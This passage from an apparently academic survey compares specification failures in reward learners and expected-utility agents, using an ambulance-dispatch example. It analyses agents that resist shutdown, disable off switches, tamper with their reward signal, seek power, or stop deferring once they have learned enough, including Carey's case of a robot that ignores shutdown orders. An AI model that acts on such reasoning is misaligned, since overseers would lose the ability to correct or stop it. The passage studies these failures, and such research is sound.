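A reward and a utility function can each omit something people value. The reversals that Skalse and colleagues proved for rewards also occur between utility functions. Goal misgeneralization affects only trained systems, because a network can learn a wrong goal from a correct reward, while an expected-utility calculation uses whatever function it is given. Several other failures are harder to classify as shared or not, partly because decision theorists and machine-learning researchers have studied them under different names.

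### Overestimated options

An agent seldom knows an option's true value, so it works from estimates. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. They define an option's true value as the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find.

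Suppose the ambulance service is comparing ten new rosters, each with a true value of 0. A consultant estimates the value of each. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate for any one roster is right on average. But the service picks the roster with the highest estimate, and the highest of ten such estimates averages 1.54. The average would be 0.56 with two rosters and 1.03 with four.

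Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution. He compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate and at most as high a true value, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as high as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and the identity of the best option doesn't depend on them. The chosen option's error must therefore average zero or more.

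If all ten new rosters are worth 0, the service may be disappointed by its choice but loses nothing by it. But if its current roster has a known value of 1, at least one of the new ones will look better about 82 percent of the time, and each switch lowers the roster's value by 1. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a single change to a system. If the change has a true effect of −1 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the measured effect is positive about 16 percent of the time and averages 0.53 in those cases.

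The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculates the results for three options with evenly spaced true values and unit errors, because a mistake in the original simulation had understated the disappointment.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
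| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse can occur even when the utility function is correct, so it isn't by itself a specification failure. It becomes one when the error is in the proxy objective. If a roster's score equals the good it does plus an unrelated error, choosing the highest-scoring roster favours large errors in the same way.

Q-learning has the same problem in tasks that last more than one step, because each update then includes the highest Q among the actions available next. Murphy identifies this "maximization bias" with the optimizer's curse and gives an example. From the starting state, going right ends the task with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Going left is the worse choice, but if the agent has tried each of ten actions there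 once, the highest estimated reward is about 1.44 on average, so going left looks better.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, simulated a single update with equally good actions and independent unit normal errors, which is Smith and Winkler's set-up under another name. They also proved a version that doesn't need independent errors. If m actions have the same true value, the errors sum to zero and the average squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is a third.

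The bias can do more damage in a learner than in a single decision, because the agent uses the inflated value of one state to update its estimates for the states that lead to it. Equal errors in all the values wouldn't change the agent's choices, but the errors usually differ between states. Van Hasselt and colleagues found large overestimates in DQN, a Q-learner that uses a deep neural network, on several Atari video games. In two of them, its scores fell when the overestimates began. A learner can try an overrated action again and correct the estimate, whereas the ambulance service may never find out what the rejected rosters were worth. However, van Hasselt and colleagues cite earlier examples in which the bias leads to worse behaviour no matter how long learning continues.

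### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend treating an estimate as evidence and combining it with prior beliefs. Suppose the service knows that rosters are worth 4 on average, with a variance of 1. The consultant puts roster A at 5, with an error variance of 1, and roster B at 6, with an error variance of 9. The service should move halfway from 4 towards the estimate for A, which gives 4.5, but only a tenth of the way towards the estimate for B, which gives 4.2, so A becomes the better choice. If the error variances were equal, both estimates would move the same fraction of the way towards 4, and B would stay ahead.

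If the prior beliefs are right, the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get such beliefs, and suggests instead choosing the option that would remain acceptable under the largest errors. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that removing the bias can make an estimate more variable. In a trial of a new treatment against an existing one, the added variability could make it impossible to tell whether the winner is worth adopting.

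Researchers correct Q-learning differently. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experiences, uses one to pick the best action and takes that action's value from the other. In the example with ten worthless rosters, this is like asking a second consultant to re-estimate the winning roster, and the second estimate would average 0. But when the actions differ in value, the first set sometimes picks an inferior one, so the method tends to underestimate the best action's value, as *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) notes. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of several estimates for each action before looking for the best action, and points out that averaging several inflated estimates can never remove the bias completely.

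These corrections help in practice. van Hasselt and colleagues got more accurate values and much higher scores on several games by adding the double method to DQN. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports less overestimation and better overall results than Double DQN across 57 games. The curse is structural for any system that maximizes uncorrected estimates, but both kinds of system can reduce it while still maximizing.

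A corrected estimate can still measure the wrong thing, as a study of language models illustrates. In beam search, a model writes several candidate steps in a chain of reasoning, a scorer rates them and the search continues from the best. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculate how many candidates n the search can usefully compare if one is better than the rest by Δ and the scorer's error has a standard deviation of σ:

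n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit is between two and three candidates when Δ equals σ, and about 91 when Δ is three times σ. The experiments covered three small language models and 5,975 questions. With a scorer trained to check reasoning steps, the widest search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. When the scorer was the model's own confidence in its text, the widest search left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 points, although the 5.4-point drop had a standard error of 3.4.

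Overestimation alone can't explain those drops. If the scorer is equally noisy about every candidate and on average rates better ones higher, the top-rated candidate is more likely to be correct than one picked at random. The formula reaches a limit only because it assumes a single correct candidate, so a wider search adds only wrong ones. If the drops are real, the confidence score probably favours certain wrong steps, such as fluent ones. The score would then be a faulty proxy, and correcting its estimates for overestimation wouldn't fix it.

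### Tampering with the signal

Systems respond differently to tampering depending on what their value function takes as input. Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before receiving them. Suppose the ambulance dispatcher has such a box and knows exactly what it does.

| Option | Score the program receives | Share of calls really reached on time |
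|---|---|---|
| Dispatch honestly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Use the box | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A program that maximizes the signal chooses the box. If a program instead judges plans by its present utility function over states of the world, defined as the share of calls actually reached, it chooses honest dispatch. It predicts that using the box would produce a perfect score, but its utility function doesn't include the score.

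Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, Hutter's idealized reward maximizer, and assumed that the environment can read and change the agent's code. They found that under reasonable conditions the reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. This happens because, once the box guarantees a reward of 1 at every step regardless of what happens to the patients, the agent can raise its return only by running for longer. With γ = 0.9, running forever gives a return of 10. If there is a 10 percent chance per step that somebody deletes the program, the expected return is 5.3, and halving that chance raises it to 6.9.

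Muehlhauser and Helm suspected that a reward maximizer might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. Ring and Orseau's result applies to an agent that understands the threat to its code. The two claims are compatible, but only the second kind of agent would resist being switched off.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents that seek a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as intended, because an agent learns nothing from a box that shows it what it has already chosen to see. The goal-seeking agent doesn't maximize a reward signal, but it recognizes its goal by what it observes, so it can satisfy that goal with false observations. Replacing a reward with a goal therefore doesn't prevent this failure if the agent checks the goal only through inputs it controls.

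In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed "observation-utility" agents, which score each possible future with their own utility function instead of adding up external rewards. Because the function covers the whole history of actions and observations, it can give a low score to any history in which the agent opens a delusion box, however good the later observations look. This works only if the designer anticipates the relevant actions or gives the agent a way to infer from its history what is really happening. *Value learners & wireheading* describes another of Dewey's agents, which is unsure of its utility function and scores each future by the functions that would seem likely if that future came about.

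Everitt and Hutter define the designer's true utility function over sequences of world states and the agent's over sequences of actions and percepts. To compare the two, they replace the designer's function with its expected value given the agent's history and put both functions on the same scale. They then define misalignment as the average absolute difference between the functions over the histories that the agent's own policy produces. A score can therefore be well aligned with patients' welfare as long as the dispatcher works honestly, and badly misaligned once it uses the box.

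AIXI is a formal decision procedure, but it is vulnerable because its utility is the sum of the rewards in its percepts. The LessWrong wiki entry *delusion box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with making this argument about AIXI before Ring and Orseau did. A reinforcement learner can be safer if it stores its reward function, predicts which states a plan will lead to and applies the stored function to those states.

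Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna developed this remedy in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which replaced the 2018 report. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function gains nothing from rewriting it, because the current function assigns no value to high scores from a future version. But if the function takes raw camera images as input, the agent could still cover the lens with a picture that scores well. The remedy is to apply the function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead, because an agent that knows the picture is false won't believe that the world has improved.

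Under the first remedy, an agent that expects a different reward function to guide it later has a reason to prevent the change, even if the change is a correction its designer wants. The 2019 paper's solution is to have the agent plan as though its current function will always guide it. Such an agent has no reason to protect the function or to change it, but it may begin plans that it abandons once the function is corrected.

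A simple Q-learner can't use either remedy, because it has no model to predict states and learns values only from the signal. It is vulnerable in principle but has to discover the box by trial. Trained language models have tampered in some experiments, though rarely. A system that is immune to the box can still game its objective by relabelling calls, because editing the list changes a real state of the world.

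### How finely to describe an outcome

Before an agent can assign values to outcomes, someone has to decide what counts as a single outcome. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage called a simplified description of the possibilities a "small world". He gave the example of a man named Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. Each of these apparently certain outcomes is really a gamble, because a convertible is worth more if Jones gets his long holiday in a warm region, and the money is worth more if someone in his family falls ill. Savage admitted that he had no exact rule for choosing a small world and thought it might always be a matter of judgment and experience.

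The ambulance service can send the nearest vehicle or the district's own. The nearest vehicle arrives on time for 90 percent of calls, but only half of these vehicles carry a paramedic. The district's own vehicle arrives on time for 80 percent of calls and always carries a paramedic. Suppose first that the service describes a call only as "on time", with a utility of 1, or "late", with a utility of 0. The nearest vehicle then has the higher expected utility, 0.90 compared with 0.80.

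Now suppose the service divides "on time" into two outcomes, with a paramedic (utility 1) and without (utility 0.4). The nearest vehicle now has an expected utility of 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.63, and the district's own still has 0.80, so the choice reverses. Adjusting the utilities could not have fixed the coarser version, because with only two outcomes the district's own vehicle has the higher expected utility only if the service values late arrivals more than punctual ones.

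Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids this reversal. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) notes that the theory gives an act the same value however one divides the possibilities. Savage's theory doesn't have this invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of "on time" can depend on the act. It is 0.7 for the nearest vehicle, which carries a paramedic half the time, and 1 for the district's own, so the results are again 0.63 and 0.80. But working out the 0.7 requires the information that the coarser description omits.

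Describing outcomes more finely isn't always better. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers climbing to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. Maurice could reply that "staying at home" and "staying at home after turning down a climb" are different outcomes, much as Sen's guest saw a difference between taking the last apple and taking one of two.

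If every difference between situations creates a new outcome, though, nobody can violate transitivity, so the axiom rules nothing out. Broome's solution is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Deciding which differences can justify a preference is a judgment about value, and it doesn't follow from the consistency axioms.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem in the choice of a state space, the set of situations that the agent treats as distinct. An accurate reward offers some protection because, as Aronowitz observes, a reward is a number attached to a time and doesn't have to follow the way the agent divides up situations. If the dispatcher's reward reflects whether a paramedic arrived, a Q-learner that doesn't represent paramedics will still learn that sending the nearest vehicle earns 0.63 on average and sending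 the district's own vehicle earns 0.80.

The protection fails when different situations call for different actions. Suppose that half of all calls are cardiac arrests and half are fractures, with these average rewards:

| Call | Nearest vehicle | District's own |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Fracture | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.75 |

A Q-learner that can distinguish the calls sends the nearest vehicle to fractures. If its state space merges the calls, it learns only average rewards and sends the district's own vehicle to every call, which is the wrong choice for fractures even though the reward is correct. If the state instead includes the complete history of every shift, no state recurs and the learner can't reuse anything it has learned. An excessively fine description likewise prevents a preference theory from ruling anything out.

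Aronowitz argues that for limited agents such as humans, the state space is itself part of what they value. She imagines Masha, who has left a religious Jewish upbringing but still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Masha no longer endorses the rule behind that question, but asking it can lead her to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" would. By the same reasoning, a designer who checks only the reward or utility function could miss values that entered through the state space. Aronowitz restricts the argument to agents with limited computing power, which include every system anyone can build.

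### Tiny chances of enormous value

Suppose a program maximizes the expected number of lives saved, and it can save ten people for certain by sending ambulances to today's calls. A stranger writes that if it sends every vehicle to an empty field instead, he will save 10¹⁵ people by a method he won't explain. The program assigns this claim a probability of one in a trillion. The expected number of lives saved is then 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 1,000, which is more than ten, so the program sends the vehicles to the field. A more sceptical program would still be vulnerable if the stranger could increase the number he promised faster than the program lowered the probability.

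Ignoring such offers consistently is hard, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. An agent could start with a guaranteed extra year of happy life and exchange it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. It could then keep making exchanges that each multiply the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.999. Each exchange looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²².

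Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it endorses every exchange, and therefore the whole series. A timid theory rejects at least one exchange, however large the prize. A designer can avoid both only by approving each exchange but not the series, which means giving up transitivity.

Putting an upper limit on utility makes a program timid. Let the utility of x years of life be x/(x + 10), which never reaches 1. Ten thousand certain years then have a utility slightly above 0.999. A 99.9 percent chance of any longer life, with no years otherwise, has an expected utility below 0.999, so the program would reject a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything even for a trillion years. Whether that is a failure depends on what the designer values. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn pointed out that Savage's axioms imply a limit on utility, so anyone who accepts all of them is committed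 to this timidity.

Without a limit, mistakes in the utility function become much more dangerous. The best option may depend mainly on the function's largest values, which belong to outcomes so remote that the designer has probably never checked them.

Reward learners mostly avoid the problem for two reasons. First, developers usually keep rewards within a fixed range. Everitt and Hutter's framework, for example, limits each reward to between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return can't exceed 100, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of anything adds at most 10⁻¹⁰ to the expected return. Second, learners that rely on experience are unlikely to encounter events this rare. A Q-learner that takes a risk a million times has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing a one-in-a-trillion outcome, so its estimate will almost certainly be the same as if the outcome were impossible.

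Neither protection is complete. If rewards have no limit, a single lucky success could raise a Q-value enormously. An agent that plans from stated probabilities, as AIXI does, can take a rare event into account without experiencing it, so only the limit on its rewards protects it.

A learner with finite experience can also miss rare disasters that the designer cares about. Suppose that driving through red lights gains 0.01 units of good per trip but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash that costs 100,000 units. The expected loss is 0.09 units per trip. After 100,000 trips, a learner has about a 90 percent chance of never having seen a crash, in which case it will estimate that running the lights is worthwhile. Limiting the size of rewards makes this worse, because the crash then counts for no more than an ordinary failure. An expected-utility calculation with the correct figures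 would show that stopping at the lights is better.

### Changing the settings

A system's behaviour depends on settings such as its utility function, its reward or the number it uses to choose an action. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study how systems behave under every possible shuffling of those settings. In their small example from the video game *Pac-Man*, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can reach either an apple or a cherry if he goes right. They give the three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order.

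| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Choice of a maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

Pac-Man avoids the ghost in four of the six possible rankings of the three outcomes, because two of those outcomes require him to stay alive. Each utility function that is highest for the ghost has two shuffled versions that are highest for a fruit.

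The theorem generalizes this count. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. Suppose that every setting that makes the system favour A can be shuffled into n different settings that make it favour B, and that no two settings that favour A lead to the same one. The system is then retargetable from A to B in n ways, and among the shuffled versions of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. This follows by counting, because each setting that favours A has n settings of its own that favour B.

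An agent doesn't have to maximize utility to favor survival. A satisficer accepts any outcome that is good enough and picks among those at random. If "good enough" means a utility of at least 5, Pac-Man's chance of choosing the ghost is one half when the ghost is worth 10 or 5, and zero when it is worth 0. None of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes makes death more likely than survival, and two make survival certain. Choosing a final outcome at random also leads to a fruit two times in three. Turner and Tadepalli include a rule whose setting is a number from 1 to 6 and which goes to the ghost only when that number is 1. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that always chooses the ghost, because changing its setting has no effect.

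The theorem applies to both reward learners and formal decision procedures, because a setting can be either the reward that a training process receives or the utility function in an expected-utility calculation. In training, the process is retargetable, while any tendency to seek power belongs to the agent it produces. Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*. If an agent chooses its first action from five options by immediate reward, at least four times as many shuffled reward functions favour one of the other four actions as favour moving down.

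They define a powerful state, roughly, as one from which an agent could do well on average across many different goals. A dead Pac-Man can achieve nothing further, so staying alive counts as seeking power. Russell made a related argument about machines that resist being switched off, but his machines plan towards a fixed objective. The theorem shows that the tendency to seek power doesn't depend on maximizing, so there is less reason to hope that a satisficer would be safe by default.

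The theorem is much weaker evidence about how likely real systems are to seek power, because "most" refers to shuffled versions of a setting, and designers don't choose settings by shuffling. If, nine times out of ten, they deliberately used one of the two orders that favour the ghost, Pac-Man would usually die, and the theorem would still be true. The same applies to mistakes. Suppose a dispatcher should hand control back at the end of a shift, and there is one way to do so and nine ways to keep it. An error that shuffled the ten utilities at random would leave a utility-maximizing dispatcher in control nine times out of ten. But an error that gave each call slightly the wrong weight might not affect the handover at all.

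Keeping options open doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, either. Pac-Man can avoid a ghost without taking anything from other people, and an ambulance that keeps some fuel in reserve has more power, in the sense of having more options, and serves its patients better. An argument that keeping options open causes harm needs a further premise, such as competition for something people need. Turner and Tadepalli describe their claim that powerful future systems would take power from humanity as speculation. They also acknowledge Turner's argument that a reward function may not describe what a trained agent pursues, so counting reward functions doesn't necessarily count the goals that training produces.

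The table compares the failures across the two kinds of system.

| Failure | Reward-learning agents | Formal decision procedures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted values | Yes | Yes | Whether the objective covers what people care about |
| Wrong goal from a correct objective | Yes | No | Whether the system has to learn its goal |
| Overestimated options | Yes, and the error can spread between states | Yes | Whether the system corrects its estimates before maximizing |
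| Tampering with the signal | Yes, unless they apply a stored reward function to predicted states | AIXI does; agents that value world states don't | What the value function takes as input |
| Too coarse a description | Yes, through the state space | Yes in Savage's theory; Jeffrey's avoids it if the agent has the finer information | Which distinctions the description omits |
| Tiny chances of enormous value | Rarely, but they can miss rare disasters | Yes, if utility has no limit | The range of values and the source of the probabilities |
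| Shuffled settings that favour power | Yes, if training is retargetable | Yes, if the rule is retargetable | How many outcomes require power, and how designers choose settings |

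## Whether uncertainty about the objective or weaker optimization prevents the failure

If a system can keep its formal decision procedure and still avoid specification failures, something more specific than the procedure itself must cause them. Researchers have tried two main ways to avoid the failures. One keeps expected utility maximization but makes the system uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to accept correction. The other leaves the objective faulty and limits how hard the system optimizes it.

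### Assistance games

Russell's replacement for the standard model is the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive identical payoffs. The payoffs depend on a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants and which only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible value of θ, and updates it as it watches the human. It still picks the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the possible values of θ.

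Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour as if that person were acting alone. In an assistance game, the human knows that the robot is learning and can act to teach it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) solved larger games of this kind. In those games the human taught the robot, and the robot got more reward by interpreting the human's actions as teaching.

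*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on how much a robot can learn from a person's choice if it ignores the possibility that the person is trying to teach it. Suppose an ambulance supervisor either cares only about speed, and so always sends the nearest vehicle, or is indifferent between that vehicle and the district's own, and so sends each half the time. A program gives the two possibilities equal odds and then sees the supervisor send the nearest vehicle. Its probability that the supervisor cares only about speed rises to two-thirds, and can't go higher on this evidence even if the program assumes that the supervisor never makes mistakes. If the program expected to be taught, an indifferent supervisor could signal indifference by sending the district's own vehicle, so sending the nearest would show that the supervisor cares only about speed.

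### The off-switch game

The simplest assistance game concerns shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

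Suppose the ambulance dispatcher has a plan for redrawing the districts that it believes is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −15 with probability 0.1. Its supervisor knows which value is correct and never errs. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5. If the dispatcher waits, the supervisor will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A dispatcher that maximizes expected utility would therefore not disable its off switch.

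Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. The result depends on the human's choice being connected to the action's value. If lightning switched the dispatcher off one time in ten, regardless of the plan's merits, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75.

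People also make mistakes. If the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.1 × ε × 15 = 9 − 10.5ε

This is more than 7.5 only when ε is below about 0.14. With a less reliable supervisor, the dispatcher does better, by its own calculation, if it disables the switch. That isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

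They also consider a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(override)

Responsiveness is how much the chance of permission rises, on average, for each extra unit of value. P(override) is the chance that the human reverses what the robot would have done. Greater uncertainty gives the robot a stronger incentive to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

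Making the robot as uncertain as possible can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at judging which actions were worth proposing, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

### When the prior is wrong

The game supports Russell's claim that a machine can maximize expected utility and still have a reason to accept shutdown, but the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are accurate. Suppose the dispatcher gives the bad case a probability of 0.01 when the correct figure is 0.10. It calculates an expected value of 9.75 for acting at once and 9.9 − 10.05ε for waiting, where ε is the supervisor's error rate, so it waits only if ε is below about 1.5 percent. If the supervisor errs 5 percent of the time, the dispatcher acts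 at once and gets 7.5 on average, when waiting would have brought about 8.5.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a more damaging case. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That robot expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human says, even if ordered to shut down. The sign is wrong and θ is 1 in 5 percent of cases, and the result is then −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 percent of cases can add at most 1.9, and no strategy by the human can give the game a positive expected value.

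The designer could program the robot to obey any shutdown order without calculating whether it should. The human can then ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the other action. This earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can find a route around it. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because working robots then shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot loses by shutting down makes it indifferent, so any small gain from avoiding the button is enough to make it do so.

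A defender of assistance games can answer that the robot fails because it assigns zero probability to its reward formula having the wrong sign. If it allowed for that error, a shutdown order would be evidence of it. Carey accepts that the theorems hold when the prior and the reward formula are free of errors. But he argues that nobody can compute with every possible set of values, so real systems will rely on approximations that leave something out. He would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small, verified piece of code. His argument is strong because people most need an off switch when the rest of the design has gone wrong, which is when the theorems' assumptions are least likely to hold.

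### Deference after the machine has learned

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites a related objection from the website Arbital, the "problem of fully updated deference". A robot defers to a human because it can learn something from them. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no reason to defer, even if it is still uncertain. It will then act on its average estimate of what they want, as Russell's own point about averaging implies.

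In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the plan. Suppose the dispatcher can also read old complaint files and believes they will reveal whether the plan is good. It then expects 9 from disabling the switch, reading the files and deciding for itself. Waiting for the supervisor is still worth 9 − 10.5ε, so the dispatcher prefers to act alone if the supervisor has any chance of erring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that other sources of information could have this effect.

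If the files settle the question, patients are better off when the dispatcher decides. But if it misreads the files, they are worse off, because it has disabled the switch the supervisor could have used to correct it. The outcome therefore depends on whether a machine's beliefs about people's values approach the truth as it learns. Russell expects machines to keep receiving evidence from people while they operate, which would preserve some reason to defer. But this evidence corrects a machine only if the machine interprets it properly.

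### Preferences and mistakes look the same

To infer people's preferences from their behaviour, a machine needs an account of how they choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns that reward into behaviour and includes the person's skill and bias. The machine observes only the behaviour.

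Suppose a supervisor sends two ambulances whenever an elderly person has a fall.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at every fall | She picks the best option | Send two |
| One vehicle at each call | She overestimates the danger of falls | Send one |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a habit | Anything |
| The opposite of whatever she does | She always picks the worst option | Do the opposite |

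All four explanations fit her behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits any behaviour if the machine can pair it with any planner. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because they already assume that the machine knows what she would do in every situation. Whatever the machine then does, there is some possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as it would from the worst mistake.

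When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but here that rule favours the wrong ones. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the supervisor's behaviour. "She wants whatever she does" requires almost no further information, whereas the explanation in the second row must also describe which of her choices are mistakes. An explanation in which she wants the opposite and always chooses badly is about as simple as the sensible one it reverses. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that somebody could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest.

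People still judge one another's mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that designers will have to build such assumptions into machines. Asking the supervisor what she wants is also sensible, but the machine must assume that her answers usually reflect her wishes. The theorem allows for machines that learn human values, but not from observation alone.

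### Treating means as ends

A machine with a plausible account of how people choose can still learn the wrong values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, she would want her AI assistant to find a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that assumed she likes vegetables would serve more of them.

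The usual formula for learning a reward from people's choices between short clips assumes that people compare the rewards collected during the clips. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider what is likely to happen afterward, so they prefer a clip that ends close to a goal. They prove that the usual formula then learns the value of each state, meaning its long-run prospects, instead of its reward, given single-step clips and unlimited data.

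The effect is large in Van Roy's three-state example, where a stepping stone worth −1 leads to a goal worth 1,000, and the agent leaves the common state one time in a hundred. With the common state set at 0, the learned reward is about 979 for the stepping stone and 990 for the goal. Under this reward, standing on the stepping stone earns 979 per step, while travelling the full circuit earns an average of about 19, so the agent again stands still. Here a standard method, given honest answers, produces a far larger error than the small one Van Roy's designer made by hand.

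The paper's practical example is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward learned from their transcripts would probably give credit for the short exercises. Since a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, the AI therapist could score best by repeating those exercises indefinitely.

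More data wouldn't correct this error. A robot that started out uncertain about the patient's wishes but used the same formula would become confident in the wrong reward and stop deferring. Developers could instead fit a formula that allows for anticipation, but they would need to know what people expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues think it may be too difficult to separate means from ends perfectly, and their example shows that a small remaining error can still cause the failure. The error is so harmful there because the agent can rarely revisit a valuable goal and there is a poor stopping place on the way to it. They leave open how often real environments have these properties.

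Making a machine uncertain about its objective moves the specification problem from the objective to the prior and the model of the person. This is still progress, because a designer no longer has to list everything people value, and a machine that is uncertain in the right way accepts correction while it learns. But uncertainty protects people only against errors to which the prior gives some probability. Errors in the model of the person are also hard to detect, because two models can predict behaviour equally well but imply different things about what the person wants.

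### Sampling from the best ordinary behaviour

Limiting optimization doesn't require the system to know where its objective is wrong. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a decision rule that replaces "choose the best option" with the following steps:

1. Start from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, for instance what human dispatchers do and how often.
2. Rank those actions by the proxy objective.
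3. Choose at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative frequencies.

With q at 1 percent, the quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million choices, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand. This holds however bad the proxy is, because at worst every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 percent. In general, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from ordinary behaviour.

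The earlier example shows the downside of this. It has 600 good policies (worth 0.6 each), 399 mediocre ones (0.4 each) and one trick (−1) that the proxy ranks highest. Suppose ordinary behaviour picks among all 1,000 at random.

| Fraction kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary behaviour) | 0.52 |
| 60.1% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.44 |
| 0.1% (a maximizer) | −1 |

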